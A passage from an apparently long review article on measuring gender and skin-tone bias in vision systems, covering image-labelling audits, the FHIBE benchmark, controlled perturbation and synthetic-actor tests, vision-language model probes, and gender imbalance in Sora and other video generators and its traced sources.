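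P(label | woman with the feature) = P(label | man with the feature).

Women in the portraits were only about 1.1 times as likely as men to have visible hair, but Google's service gave the label "hairstyle" to more than half of the women and hardly any of the men. Although each "hairstyle" label was accurate, someone who used the service's labels to summarise the portraits would conclude that the women's pictures were about appearance and the men's about work.

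Smiling seems to show the same pattern. The researchers counted 91% of the women and 86% of the men as smiling. The service labelled more than 90% of the women but under 25% of the men as smiling, so at most three in ten of the smiling men received the label. Schwemmer and colleagues advise against relying on this example, because people disagree about what counts as a smile.

Google's service also failed to detect women more often than men. A feature that detected people and labelled them as men or women found 75.5% of the women in the portraits and 85.8% of the men. Labelling women as men explains little of this gap, because the service reported a man where there was none in only 1.8% of cases. In the more varied Twitter pictures, it found 25.8% of the women that crowd workers had seen and 45.3% of the men.

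Auditing a dataset with such a tool can undercount women relative to men. If a collection of pictures like those on Twitter showed equal numbers of women and men, the service would find 25.8 women for every 45.3 men, so women would appear to make up 36% of the people.

### Product changes and the missing training data

These audits describe products as they were between 2017 and 2020, and some have since changed a great deal. Schwemmer and colleagues note that Google had removed gender identification from all its public services by November 2020. IBM left the market and withdrew its face analysis service. Amazon's service returned gender when it was audited in 2018, and AWS was still defending the feature in January 2019. NIST's regular tests don't provide newer results for gender classifiers, because its 2026 face analysis programme covers age estimation, image quality and the detection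 of manipulated or fake faces, but not gender.

A service that withdraws its gender labels can no longer directly misgender its customers' users, which answers part of the objection to inferring gender from appearance. It can still tag women by their hair and men by their jobs. Auditors can still test for that using their own records of who is in each picture.

A product audit is strong evidence that customers got worse results for some groups at the time of the test, but much weaker evidence about the cause. In the retest, Microsoft's new version correctly classified nearly all of the same portraits of darker-skinned women, which rules out the explanation that the portraits were too poor to classify. IBM and Microsoft both suggested that better training data had made the difference. But they released whole new versions, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from new data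 and how much from changes to the model, training method or cut-off.

NIST also suspects the training data. Its *FRTE Demographics* explains that false matches can become more common for groups under-represented in the training data, and elsewhere NIST adds that developers seldom train their algorithms to equalise false match rates. It attributes many false non-matches to how the photo was taken, for example when dark skin is underexposed or a tall person has to look down into the lens. These judgements are informed by tests of hundreds of algorithms, but NIST sees only the algorithms' output, not their training data.

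The same problem affects the tags. A service might rarely apply the tag "suit" to women because its training pictures showed few women in suits, or because engineers adjusted which labels it displays. Either would produce the same tags. Telling these causes apart requires either test pictures that differ in only one respect or access to the training data.

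## Controlled tests of what drives a model's errors

When a vision system makes more mistakes on photographs of women than on photographs of men, the cause may be a confound, meaning another difference between the two sets of photographs, such as pose, hair, lighting or setting. Researchers can record enough about each photograph to compare ones that are otherwise similar. They can also change one feature of a picture and see whether the system's answer changes.

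### FHIBE and its cost

Sony AI built the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) to allow like-for-like comparisons. Xiang and colleagues published it in *Nature* in November 2025. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Participants reported their own pronouns, age, ancestry and skin tone, and described their hair, their surroundings and what they were doing. Annotators outlined body parts and clothing and marked 33 points on each body. The team asked for pronouns rather than gender identity because pronouns are more likely to be public already. Researchers can use these self-reported pronouns to check whether a model misgenders someone, rather than only whether it disagrees with an annotator.

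Everyone pictured signed a consent form, and their median pay was 12 times the local minimum wage. They can withdraw at any time and keep their payment, in which case Sony AI tries to replace the image with a similar one. Before publication, the team used an image generator to paint over bystanders, number plates and other personal details in about one image in ten.

To build FHIBE, Sony AI bought 28,703 images for nearly $308,500, or $10.75 each, and spent about $450,000 more on quality checks, legal services and a data platform. The total is about $74 per published image, not counting the salaries of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project at least part-time over two to three years. Even at $10.75 an image, a collection the size of LAION-400M would cost $4.3 billion. FHIBE is for testing models, and its makers did not train any on it.

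Nearly two thirds of the images were left out of the published set. The team rejected 6,868 for poor quality or for breaking the project's rules, and 5,855 for problems with consent or copyright forms. It removed another 3,848 because the sender might not have been the person pictured. Fair pay may have encouraged such fraud. Suppliers paid more for people who were hard to recruit, such as older people, and the removed images disproportionately showed older people, lighter skin and European, American or Oceanian ancestry. In a final check of 400 remaining participants, the team found pictures of 14 online and removed those people too. At that rate, about 3.5% of the participants who were not checked this way may not be who they said they were.

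### Baldness, hairstyles and hidden bodies

Xiang and colleagues ran existing models on eight tasks, such as finding faces and outlining people. They scored each model on each image, then trained decision trees to predict the score from the recorded features. A decision tree splits the images by one feature at a time, such as whether any hair is visible, so it is easy to see which features go with low scores.

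Face detectors were more accurate for people with "she" pronouns than for people with "he" pronouns. For one detector, RetinaFace, a lack of visible hair explained a significant part of the gap. In the "he" images, having no visible hair often meant baldness, which made the face harder to find. In the "she" images, it was rarer and usually meant close-fitting headwear that left the outline of the face clear. Part of RetinaFace's apparent gender gap therefore came from its lower accuracy on bald people.

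In face verification, where a model decides whether two photographs show the same person, all three models tested did worse on "she" images. The researchers traced this to hairstyles, which varied more among these participants. The finding supports a 2012 suggestion that some groups may stay harder to recognise even after balanced training. It also suggests that developers could make the model less sensitive to hair instead of collecting more photographs of women.

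Hair may not fully explain the gap between women's and men's scores. Each score was the share of same-person pairs that a model accepted when its threshold was set to accept 0.1% of different-person pairs from the same group. If a model rates different women in a dataset as more similar than different men, keeping to that 0.1% requires a stricter threshold for women, which alone would lower their score. NIST found that false matches are more common among women, which suggests that this effect could matter here.

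Skin-tone results for person detection, which means finding whole people in an image, depended on the benchmark. Detectors were more accurate for people with darker skin in FHIBE and for people with lighter skin in FACET. Their accuracy also varied with pose, whether people were hugging, the shape of the image and how much of the body was visible. When Xiang and colleagues looked only at images with most of the body visible, they found no significant difference between skin tones for Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector.

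Partly hidden bodies could therefore explain the disagreement. If lighter-skinned people are more often partly hidden in one dataset and darker-skinned people in the other, the same detector will seem biased in opposite directions. The check doesn't prove this, because detectors make few mistakes on fully visible people, which leaves little room for a gap between groups. The two datasets also record skin tone differently. FHIBE's participants chose their own skin type from the six on the Fitzpatrick scale, while FACET's annotators judged strangers on another scale.

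The largest gaps were between groups defined by several attributes at once. The measure was

gap = 1 − (median score of the worst group ÷ median score of the best group),

so medians of 0.6 and 0.8 give a gap of 0.25. RetinaFace did best on women of Asian ancestry with the lightest skin type and worst on men of African ancestry with the second-lightest. Another face detector, MTCNN, did best on women of African ancestry with the second-lightest type and worst on men of European ancestry with the fourth. Although the researchers compared only groups of at least ten people and corrected for the number of tests, the biggest of many gaps between small groups is likely to be an overestimate. The contradictory rankings are a good reason to test each model separately.

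### A neutral label for men

Xiang and colleagues also had CLIP choose between gendered and neutral descriptions for each image. It chose a neutral one for 69% of the "he" images but only 38% of the "she" images, which they interpret as treating men as the default person. A neutral description isn't an error, and some critics of gender recognition would prefer it for everyone, but CLIP's choices specified women's gender more often than men's. CLIP may have learned this from captions, since Seshadri and colleagues found that caption writers mention gender more often when it is unusual for the job. CLIP also relied heavily on hair, and often misgendered people whose hairstyles were atypical for their pronouns, such as men with long hair.

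When the researchers blacked out the people in the photographs, CLIP became better at recognising indoor scenes and worse at recognising outdoor ones, so it seems to treat a person as a sign that a scene is outdoors. The effect was strongest for people of African ancestry. CLIP also labelled scenes with people of African or Asian ancestry "rural" more often, but this is weaker evidence of bias because those participants may have taken more of their pictures in the countryside.

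BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, was about five times as likely to get a "she" pronoun wrong as a "he" pronoun. When the researchers asked why a person was likeable, it gave answers such as "because she is a woman". When they asked what crime the person had committed, a question with no proper answer, it produced toxic replies more often for men, people with darker skin, and people of African or Asian ancestry. CLIP and BLIP-2 are both old models, though many systems still use CLIP.

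### Small changes to the same photographs

The usual benchmarks for gender bias contain photographs of different women and men in different places. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the surroundings affect their scores. The study used gender-labelled images from COCO, MIAP, FACET and PHASE, a set of captioned web images.

Initial tests confirmed that people's surroundings differ by gender in all four datasets. A classifier given only a list of the objects in an image guessed the person's gender correctly 71% to 81% of the time, where chance is 50%. Given only the background, it was right 58% to 66% of the time. Lighting gave almost no information about gender except in PHASE.

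They then blacked out some of the objects, blurred the background, shifted the colours or changed the brightness, and checked that viewers could still recognise people's gender. For models that answer questions, they asked things like "Can this person become a teacher?" and calculated

bias score = share of "yes" answers for men − share of "yes" answers for women.

For CLIP and similar models, they used MaxSkew, the test for stereotypes that Ramos and colleagues also used, with texts such as "A photo of a doctor". In both cases, the effect of an edit was

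change = |score before − score after| ÷ |score before|.

The table gives some of the results for hiding objects.

| Model and benchmark | 10% of objects hidden | 20% hidden | 30% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, FACET | 41.0% | 2.5% | 68.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5, FACET | 18.9% | 36.6% | 54.8% |
| InternVL-2.5, MIAP | 48.9% | 42.6% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2-VL, PHASE | 1.6% | 5.3% | 7.5% |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32), FACET | 21.9% | 25.0% | 24.2% |

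Blurring could have even larger effects. The mildest blur changed LLaVA-OneVision's score on COCO by 166%, but LLaVA-1.5's by only 6%. Changes in brightness mostly moved the scores by less than 10%, as expected, since brightness has little to do with gender in these images.

The largest percentages are less alarming than they look, because Hirota and colleagues left out only scores below 0.005. A gap between men and women that grows from one percentage point to two therefore counts as a 100% change. Qwen2-VL had the lowest bias score of the question-answering models on the original FACET images, which helps explain its large swings. Its score also changed by 41% with a tenth of the objects hidden but by only 2.5% with a fifth hidden, which looks more like noise than a steady dependence on objects. The measure ignores direction, so random ups and downs don't cancel out.

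Hiding objects changed the models' rankings, which is a more serious problem. Qwen2-VL went from the least biased model on FACET to the second most biased. A company that chose a model by its benchmark score could easily have chosen a different one if the pictures had been slightly altered.

Hirota and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a benchmark free of such confounds, because nobody can label and balance every colour and background, and generated pictures bring biases of their own. They recommend publishing each bias score together with how much it changes under edits like these. They would trust a model with a gap of 0.05 that changes by 10% more than one with a gap of 0.03 that changes by 50%. They also suggest a combined score,

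combined score = bias × (1 + α × change),

where α is a weight that the user chooses. With α at 1, their two example models score 0.055 and 0.045, so the unstable one still comes out ahead. The formula agrees with their own judgement only if α is above 2, and they don't say how to choose it. Publishing the two numbers separately seems more useful.

They conclude that current benchmarks measure responses to the surroundings instead of gender bias. I would separate whether women get worse answers from what causes those answers, because the two questions need different tests. If women's photographs more often show kitchens and a model rates people in kitchens as less suited to management, women get worse answers whether or not the model has recognised their gender. Someone auditing a product would want to count that, but someone trying to repair the model needs to know whether the kitchen or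 the woman's appearance caused it, which the original score can't show. Blurring every background doesn't fully answer this either, since it also removes information the model needs for other reasons.

### Synthetic actors with identical movements

With simulated people, researchers can change one trait, such as skin color, and keep everything else in the picture fixed. Băltărețu, Benschop and van Gemert (2026), at Delft University of Technology, did this for video in *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models*. They applied recordings of real human movements to computer-generated bodies and rendered each performance with seven skin textures, from light to dark. Combining these textures with 20 actions, 10 movements per action, two camera distances and three backgrounds produced 8,400 short videos.

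They started with five models trained on Kinetics-400, but two did little better than guessing on the synthetic videos, which left MViT, SlowFast and TC-CLIP. For the skin-tone comparison, they kept only the camera distance and background that worked best for each action. That left 200 performances, each in seven versions that differed only in the actor's skin. For every pair of textures, they calculated

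divergence rate = performances with a different predicted action ÷ all performances.

All three models changed some of their predictions when only the actor's skin colour changed. TC-CLIP was the most accurate on these videos but also changed its predictions most often. In one example, a model labelled a light-skinned actor's cartwheel correctly but labelled the same cartwheel by a dark-skinned actor "capoeira", an Afro-Brazilian martial art. This might be because the capoeira clips in Kinetics mostly show darker-skinned people, but the study didn't check.

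Băltărețu and colleagues tested whether some pairs of textures caused more changes than others. Several pairs did at the usual 5% level, but seven textures make 21 pairs, so about one pair per model should pass by chance. Few of the differences remained significant after a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows. The study shows that skin texture can change a prediction, but gives little evidence of a consistent bias involving particular skin tones.

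Even the changed predictions are hard to interpret without a comparison. When a model gives two actions nearly equal scores, any small change in the pixels can change its prediction, so a new shirt colour might have changed just as many predictions. Choosing the best background and camera distance could also have hidden some bias, because a model may rely less on who is performing an action when the action is clearly visible.

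The test varied skin tone but not gender, which would be harder to isolate. The simulation software offers male, female and neutral bodies, so a similar test of gender is possible, but people also judge gender from hair, clothes and movement. Changing only the body may produce a figure whose gender viewers can't identify, and if all these cues change at once, researchers can't tell which one the model used.

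### Real photographs and synthetic people

A study of real photographs can find causes that nobody thought of in advance. Someone designing a synthetic test of face detectors might not have included baldness, for example. But a study of real photographs can adjust only for what someone recorded. FHIBE's participants chose their own hairstyles, cameras and surroundings, so an apparent effect of hair could still be due to an unrecorded difference.

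Consent and careful collection also make photographs less varied. People in FHIBE tend to stand close to the camera, in the middle of the picture. The Vendi score, which rises with visual variety, is 69.6 for FHIBE, 86.2 for COCO, 93.5 for FACET and 151.2 for MIAP. On many tasks, models do better on FHIBE than on photographs from the web, so error rates measured on it may be too low for street scenes. Participants also had to pass a short English test, which excluded many people in the countries FHIBE covers.

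Synthetic people solve the problem of unrecorded differences because the researcher controls every pixel, but the researcher has to assume that models treat the simulation like real footage. Băltărețu and colleagues found that an autumn park background made models more likely to predict a few actions, such as golf, whatever the actor was doing. If a model shows no bias on synthetic videos, it may be fair, or the videos may be too unlike its training data. A finding of bias is easier to trust, at least as proof that the feature can affect the model.

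The two kinds of test work best in sequence. Tests on real photographs can suggest that baldness causes a model to miss faces, and a simulation could then check this by rendering the same head with and without hair.

### When the picture doesn't show gender

A picture of a firefighter in full gear may give a model no clue to gender except the job. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) used Google's Gemini to generate pictures of faceless or hidden figures at work, 60 for each of 15 occupations. A human checker discarded any with visible signs of gender. The researchers then showed the remaining pictures to four fairly small open models.

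Three of the models almost always avoided mentioning gender when asked to describe what the person was doing. LLaVA, the exception, called 80% of the delivery drivers and 57% of the cleaners male. The researchers then asked each model to guess "male" or "female" in one word. The table compares the share of "female" answers with women's share of each occupation in the United States.

| Occupation | Women in the workforce | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL |
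|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 4.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pilot | 7.0% | 37% | 42% | 12% | 12% |
| Scientist | 49.4% | 12% | 12% | 2% | 2% |
| Florist | 66.0% | 15% | 17% | 12% | 18% |
| Cleaner | 86.4% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Nurse | 87.3% | 67% | 65% | 42% | 53% |
| Hairdresser | 92.0% | 12% | 12% | 3% | 8% |
| Preschool teacher | 97.1% | 60% | 53% | 27% | 47% |
| Make-up artist | 98.0% | 88% | 80% | 60% | 88% |

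The models mostly guessed "male", even for hairdressers and cleaners. COCO's annotators and caption writers seem to have had a similar tendency. Forcing a model to guess exaggerates its bias, though, because a model that rates "male" as only slightly more likely for every picture will answer "male" every time.

The results for pilots don't fit a simple male default. All four models labeled pilots as female more often than expected from the workforce figures, and both Qwen models labeled more pilots than florists as female. Something in the pictures besides the occupation must have influenced the answers. For example, the image generator may have drawn its faceless florists with broader shoulders than its pilots, and the checker may have missed the difference or not counted it as a sign of gender.

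Marin-Llobet and colleagues also examined the models' internal layers, which process an image as a set of small patches. For each patch at each layer, they found the 20 closest words in a list balanced between female words such as "mother" and male words such as "father". They then calculated an average score, counting each female word as 1 and each male word as −1. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the scores leaned female in the middle layers but fell sharply towards the end, and most of the final answers were "male". For occupations such as firefighter, the scores leaned male throughout.

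Researchers removed the gender signal from one of the middle layers in Qwen2-VL to test whether those layers mattered. The share of nurses the model called female fell from 65% to 30%, though the test used only 20 pictures per occupation. In *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) swapped the gender word in the question instead of altering the picture. They found that the layers with the strongest effect on the answer were poor predictors of where a correction would work.

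The cleanest test in the study changed only the colour of one piece of clothing. A pink hat roughly halved the male lean for construction workers inside Qwen2-VL, and pink scrubs more than doubled the female lean for nurses compared with blue ones. So a model can pick up gender from clothing colour, separately from the person's body or job. The evidence that these results hold for real photographs is weaker. The researchers compared the layer scores on ten real photographs per occupation with those on the generated ones. The scores correlated strongly for construction workers (0.90) but less so for nurses (0.64, not statistically significant), and the nurse set also included doctors.

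### Questions about video

Bias tests for models that answer questions about video are at an earlier stage. *Understanding and Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, both since replaced by newer versions. In its largest fairness test, the models responded to prompts about 1,592 clips chosen to cover gender, age, skin colour and occupation. Another model, DeepSeek, compared each response with a reference description to judge whether the response was biased. The reported "stereotype" rates ranged from 18.0% for Oryx-34B to 74.3% for MiniCPM-V-2.6.

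These rates probably measure accuracy as much as stereotyping. DeepSeek was instructed to count a description as unfair or biased if it differed significantly in meaning from the reference. A model could therefore fail for mistaking a woman repairing a bicycle for a woman riding one, even if no stereotype was involved. Larger models tend to describe videos more accurately, which would also explain why they did better than smaller ones from the same family (20.0% against 43.7% for LLaVA-Video).

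In a second test, Wang and colleagues showed each model generated videos of people of different genders, ages and skin tones in six professions, including nurse and firefighter, and asked whether the person was qualified for the job. For each attribute, they calculated a p-value, the probability of differences at least as large as those observed if the attribute had no effect on the answers. A low p-value is evidence that the answers depend on the attribute, and a high one means that the test found no such evidence. Wang and colleagues instead treat high p-values as a sign of persistent bias, which is the opposite of the usual interpretation.

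On the usual reading, the test found an effect of gender in LLaVA-Video-72B (p below 0.005) and LLaVA-OneVision (0.01), and a borderline one in LLaVA-Video-7B (0.05), when the models were given only the video. Claude and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which the paper describes as persistently biased, had p-values of 0.97 for gender. Thirteen of the 22 models in this test shared the same three p-values for gender, age and skin tone, which suggests that they gave identical answers, perhaps "yes" to nearly everyone. A p-value also doesn't show which gender a model favoured or by how much.

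A third test comes closer to a controlled comparison because it kept the question the same and changed the video. It paired each of 261 stereotyped statements about gender, age, race and other attributes with either a related video or an irrelevant one showing plain colours, nature or visual noise. GPT-4o agreed with 12.3% of the statements when the video was related and 8.5% to 11.2% when it wasn't, so most of its agreement came from the text. LiveCC, a small open model, agreed with 9.2% when shown related videos and 0.4% when shown nature scenes. Oryx-34B, which had the lowest "stereotype" rate on the 1,592 clips, agreed with 20.4% when the video was related, the second-highest rate in this test.

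## Gender in videos made by text-to-video models

A text-to-video model turns a prompt, such as "A doctor working", into a short clip. When the prompt doesn't mention gender, the clip still has to show someone, so an auditor can generate many clips and compare the genders of the people in them with a baseline. Most of these audits examined OpenAI's Sora, while studies of the bias's source used open models.

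### How bias can enter a video generator

Most text-to-video models are diffusion models. They start from random noise and remove some of it at each of perhaps 50 steps, until a video remains. A text encoder, often CLIP's, first turns the prompt into an embedding, which guides every step. At each step, the model estimates the noise with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference:

noise estimate = estimate without prompt + α × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt).

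A typical value of α is 7.5, so even a slight association between "doctor" and men in the embedding could greatly affect the clip.

Bias from data can enter a text-to-video model in three places. The text encoder learned its associations from captioned web images, and the training videos show who usually does what. Many video models also start from a text-to-image model and keep some of what it learned from pictures.

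The third is later tuning on human preferences. People pick the better picture from each pair of generated pictures, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then adjust the video model so that the reward model scores its output higher. If people tended to pick pictures of men, the video model may start to show men more often.

### Sora's nurses and chief executives

For *Gender Bias in Text-to-Video Generation Models*, Nadeem, Sohail and colleagues (2025) ran 12 prompts through Sora ten times each, producing 120 five-second clips. All the nurses and secretaries were women, and all the muscular people were men. Chief executives were overwhelmingly men, while doctors were fairly balanced. Sora mostly showed women for "attractive", "frail", "shy" and "emotional", and men for "confident" and "rational". According to Kapwing's *AI Diversity Report*, WIRED reporters saw similar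 patterns, with male pilots and professors and female flight attendants and receptionists.

Ten clips per prompt can reveal only large differences. If Sora showed a man in three quarters of its clips of some occupation, a sample of ten would show only men about one time in 18.

Sora followed prompts that named a gender, producing male nurses on request. But when Nadeem and colleagues added "It could be male or female" to the prompt for a chief executive, all ten clips still showed men. They take this as a sign of deep-rooted bias. But the added sentence is a weak test because it allows either gender without requesting a mix. Sora also generates each clip separately, so it can't balance the genders across them.

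### The Video Embedding Association Test

In *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026) extended Steed and Caliskan's image test to video, measuring associations instead of counting people. They generated 3,660 Sora clips in sets of 30, used CLIP to compute an embedding for a frame every quarter of a second, and averaged the 20 embeddings from each clip. Pleasant clips came from prompts such as "love" and "heaven", and unpleasant ones from prompts such as "filth" and "murder". As in the image test, the effect size (d) is the difference, in standard deviations, between how strongly two groups are associated with pleasant rather than unpleasant content. By convention, a d above 0.8 is large.

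Sun and colleagues first checked the test on subjects most people agree on. Flowers scored as more pleasant than insects (d = 1.54), and musical instruments as more pleasant than weapons (d = 1.18). For ten other subjects, including rainbows and garbage dumps, the scores correlated strongly (0.91) with people's ratings of photographs. Half of those subjects were very pleasant and half very unpleasant, so the correlation mainly shows that the test can tell the two extremes apart.

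In the main tests, women were associated with pleasantness more strongly than men were (1.07), and European Americans more strongly than African Americans (1.13). These figures may partly reflect CLIP, since Ghate and colleagues measured similar associations in CLIP models themselves. The Sora study did not run the same test on real footage of women and men, so it does not show how much Sora adds.

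A second version of the test measures whether clips of one occupation are more similar to clips of men or of women. Across 17 occupations, the results correlated at 0.93 with men's share of the US workforce in each occupation. Sora's associations therefore follow roughly the same order as the job statistics, though they may be stronger or weaker. Ten of the occupations were chosen because they are associated with one gender, and including such extremes makes a high correlation more likely.

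For doctors, the test found no association with either gender (d = −0.04), although human annotators saw men in more than 27 of the 30 clips. This is probably because the doctors wore medical clothing and the men and women in the comparison clips did not. When Sun and colleagues instead compared the doctors with clips of "male doctors" and "female doctors", d rose above 0.8. A score near zero is therefore weak evidence of balance, and a simple count of men and women would have been more informative.

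They also added a sentence to the prompts asking for unbiased clips without stereotypes. For occupations associated with men, the association moved close to zero, but nurses and elementary school teachers became even more associated with women. Janitors and postal workers, who had leaned slightly towards European Americans, became associated with African Americans. The added sentence seems to have pushed the clips towards women and Black people whatever the starting point. Some shifts are too small to rely on. For Nobel Peace Prize winners, d went from −0.10 to −0.23 with one wording and −0.26 with another, which could easily be chance with 30 clips per set.

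Most of the clips showed a face on a grey background, which few users would want. Sun and colleagues therefore generated 30 more clips with more detailed scenes, such as a pilot talking to air traffic control, and annotators saw largely the same gender patterns.

### Newer generators

Both research teams tested the original Sora, which is no longer available. OpenAI removed it for US users on 13 March 2026, according to TechInformed. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* lists 26 April 2026 as the end date for the Sora website and app, and 24 September for developers' access. OpenAI also dropped its plans to add video generation to ChatGPT, as Field (2026) reported in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*.

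In October 2025, Kapwing, a company that offers several video models to its customers, compared four newer generators: Sora 2, Google's Veo 3, Kling and Hailuo Minimax. It asked for up to 25 people with the same job in a single video, and staff recorded the gender they perceived. Men made up 89.16% of the chief executives. Women made up 21.62% of the lawyers, compared with 41.2% of real American lawyers, and Hailuo showed no female lawyers. Women's share was 8.67 percentage points below the real figure across high-paying jobs and 7.01 points below it across low-paying jobs.

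Differences between generators were larger than these averages. Women's share of dishwashers in Sora 2's videos was 53 percentage points above their real share, while their share of teachers in Hailuo's videos was 61 points below.

Kapwing doesn't give the number of people behind each percentage. If each generator made one video per job, the percentages could correspond to 74 men among 83 chief executives, and 8 women among 37 lawyers or 16 among 74. People in the same video aren't independent examples, because a model that generates one man in a suit may repeat him in the same scene. The gap for chief executives is large enough to take seriously, but the rankings of individual generators are not reliable.

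Counting the people in a video also doesn't show how the story portrays them. Park, Min and colleagues (2026) studied this in still images in *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, using commercial generators including GPT-Image-2. Their prompts covered seven kinds of bias, including gender, and described two people without saying which one had a certain trait or problem. On average, 25.9% of the photographs matched the stereotype, and the share was 9.6 percentage points higher for storyboards and 18.2 points higher for comics. In one comparison, a blind person received practical help, while a female nurse depended emotionally on a man. If longer videos resemble storyboards in this respect, tests with five-second clips of one person will underestimate the bias.

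### Tracing the bias to the text encoder

Zhong, Song and colleagues (2026) conclude in *FAIRT2V* that gender bias in video generators comes mainly from the text encoder. They took 16 occupations and gave CLIP three versions of each prompt, such as "A CEO is writing a report", "A male CEO is writing a report" and "A female CEO is writing a report". The difference between the male and female embeddings gives a gender direction for that occupation. They averaged these directions, giving more weight to occupations whose neutral prompt was clearly closer to one gender. The gender-leaning score measures how far the neutral prompt points along the average direction:

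gender-leaning score = neutral embedding · average gender direction.

The dot stands for the dot product, which is zero when the two vectors are unrelated. They then generated 100 clips each of chief executives, doctors, nurses and teachers with the open model Open-Sora, which is not an OpenAI product. The chief executives and doctors were mostly men, and the nurses and teachers were mostly women, as the scores predicted.

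This match is weak evidence about where the pattern comes from, because training videos with the same stereotypes would have produced the same pattern, and most people could have predicted it without any scores.

The remedy is a stronger test because it changes the embedding and leaves the video model alone. Suppose the neutral prompt lies at an angle of 20° from "male CEO" and 30° from "female CEO". The method replaces it with a point between the two, whose distance from "male CEO" is

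30 ÷ (20 + 30) = 60% of the way to "female CEO".

It therefore goes past the midpoint to compensate for the original bias. The model uses the new embedding only in the early steps, which largely determine who appears, then switches back to the original to keep the video smooth.

Zhong and colleagues generated 60 clips per occupation and compared their method with FairDiff, which inserts "male person" or "female person" into the prompt at random. They report a balance score that is 0 for an equal split and 0.216 if every clip shows the same gender. Converted to percentages, the human labels give approximately these shares for whichever gender was more common:

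| Occupation | Open-Sora | With FairDiff | With FairT2V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 100% | 58% | 78% |
| Doctor | 96% | 50% | 68% |
| Nurse | 99% | 61% | 71% |
| Teacher | 63% | 56% | 62% |

FairT2V greatly reduced the three large imbalances. Random gender words worked even better on this measure, but 24 participants most often ranked FairT2V's videos highest for quality. The balance for teachers got worse after the correction according to Gemini's automatic labels (roughly 70% instead of 62%), but almost no change appeared in the human labels. With 60 clips, a difference of that size could be noise.

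Open-Sora has a second text encoder, T5, in addition to CLIP. When Zhong and colleagues adjusted T5, alone or together with CLIP, clips of chief executives and doctors were about as unbalanced as with no correction. They call this over-correction, which would mean that most of the people were now women, but the balance score can't confirm this because it doesn't record which gender is more common. Either way, adjusting T5 cancelled the benefit of adjusting CLIP, so CLIP isn't the only encoder that affects gender.

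The experiments show that changing the text embedding can change the gender of the person in a clip, but they do not show that the bias began in the embedding. Adding "female" to the prompt also changes the person's gender, yet that does not mean leaving the word out caused the bias. To find the source, researchers could train the same video model once on gender-balanced videos and once on unbalanced ones, keeping the text encoder fixed.

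### Following preferences into the videos

*From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) examines the last stage of training. Its test, VideoBiasEval, uses 42 verbs, including "bake", "sweep", "fish" and "lift", in prompts such as "A person is baking cookies in a cozy kitchen". A second set of prompts also names one of seven ethnicities, which gives 294 combinations of verb and ethnicity. The researchers generated ten clips per prompt and had three vision-language models label the person in 16 frames of each clip. A majority vote decided the final gender label, which was always "man" or "woman". On 400 clips, these labels correlated at 0.89 with human labels.

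The gender results come from the prompts that name an ethnicity, because the models otherwise showed almost only White people (91% of ModelScope's clips, for example). Cai and colleagues report a score from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men), which converts to a percentage in the same way as Guilbeault's. Men appeared in 74% of ModelScope's clips and 88% of VideoCrafter2's. InstructVideo, a version of ModelScope tuned on preferences, reached 76%, an increase that could be due to chance. T2V-Turbo, a tuned version of VideoCrafter2, reached 92%, a statistically significant increase.

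Cai and colleagues looked for the source of such shifts in two datasets in which people chose between pictures. They used pairs where one picture showed a man and the other a woman. In HPDv2, people chose the man more often for 18 of 26 verbs, and in Pick-a-Pic they chose the woman more often for 11 of 18. Neither pattern is strong. If people had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would occur about one time in 13, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 7 about half the time.

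The researchers then measured how reward models score otherwise similar pictures of men and women, and used each model to tune a faster version of VideoCrafter2. HPSv2.0 was trained on HPDv2 and PickScore on Pick-a-Pic, while the training data for HPSv2.1 is unpublished. The last two reward models in the table are the researchers' own.

| Reward model used for tuning | Its preference (positive for men) | Men's share of clips |
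|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | 0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Trained to prefer men | 1.53 | 98% |
| Trained to prefer women | −0.74 | 65% |

For their own reward models, Cai and colleagues generated 100 pictures of men and 100 of women for each verb and ethnicity. They paired every man with every woman, which gave 2.94 million pairs, and for each model they marked the same gender as better in every pair. They also added about 538,000 pairs of pictures without faces. Tuning towards women cut men's share from 90% to 65%. Curated preferences can therefore steer a generator, though men were still a clear majority.

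The direction of each shift fits the claim that video models inherit the reward model's bias, but the size of the shifts doesn't. HPSv2.1 hardly preferred either gender on average, and its preference wasn't measurably different from that of CLIP, the model it was built from. Yet it lowered men's share more than the reward model trained to prefer women did. Something other than the average gender preference must have contributed. Perhaps HPSv2.1 gives higher scores to certain faces, clothes or lighting that appear more often with women.

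T2V-Turbo's developers also used HPSv2.1, but the share of men in its videos rose instead of falling. They combined HPSv2.1 with two other models that score videos, which may explain the difference. Knowing which gender one reward model scores higher is therefore not enough to predict how tuning will change a generator.

Cai and colleagues also measured whether a person's apparent gender stays the same throughout a clip:

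stability = frames whose label matches the clip's majority label ÷ all labelled frames.

If 15 of 16 frames are labeled "woman" and one is labeled "man", stability is about 94%. Before tuning, 88.5% of the clips were perfectly stable. After tuning, the figure was 98.3% with HPSv2.0, 94.4% with HPSv2.1 and 94.1% with PickScore. Cai and colleagues warn that greater stability makes stereotypes look more natural and makes them harder to notice. The gain is mostly a sign of better video rather than a bias in itself, since it also occurred with the two reward models that made the clips more balanced.

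### How the two explanations fit together

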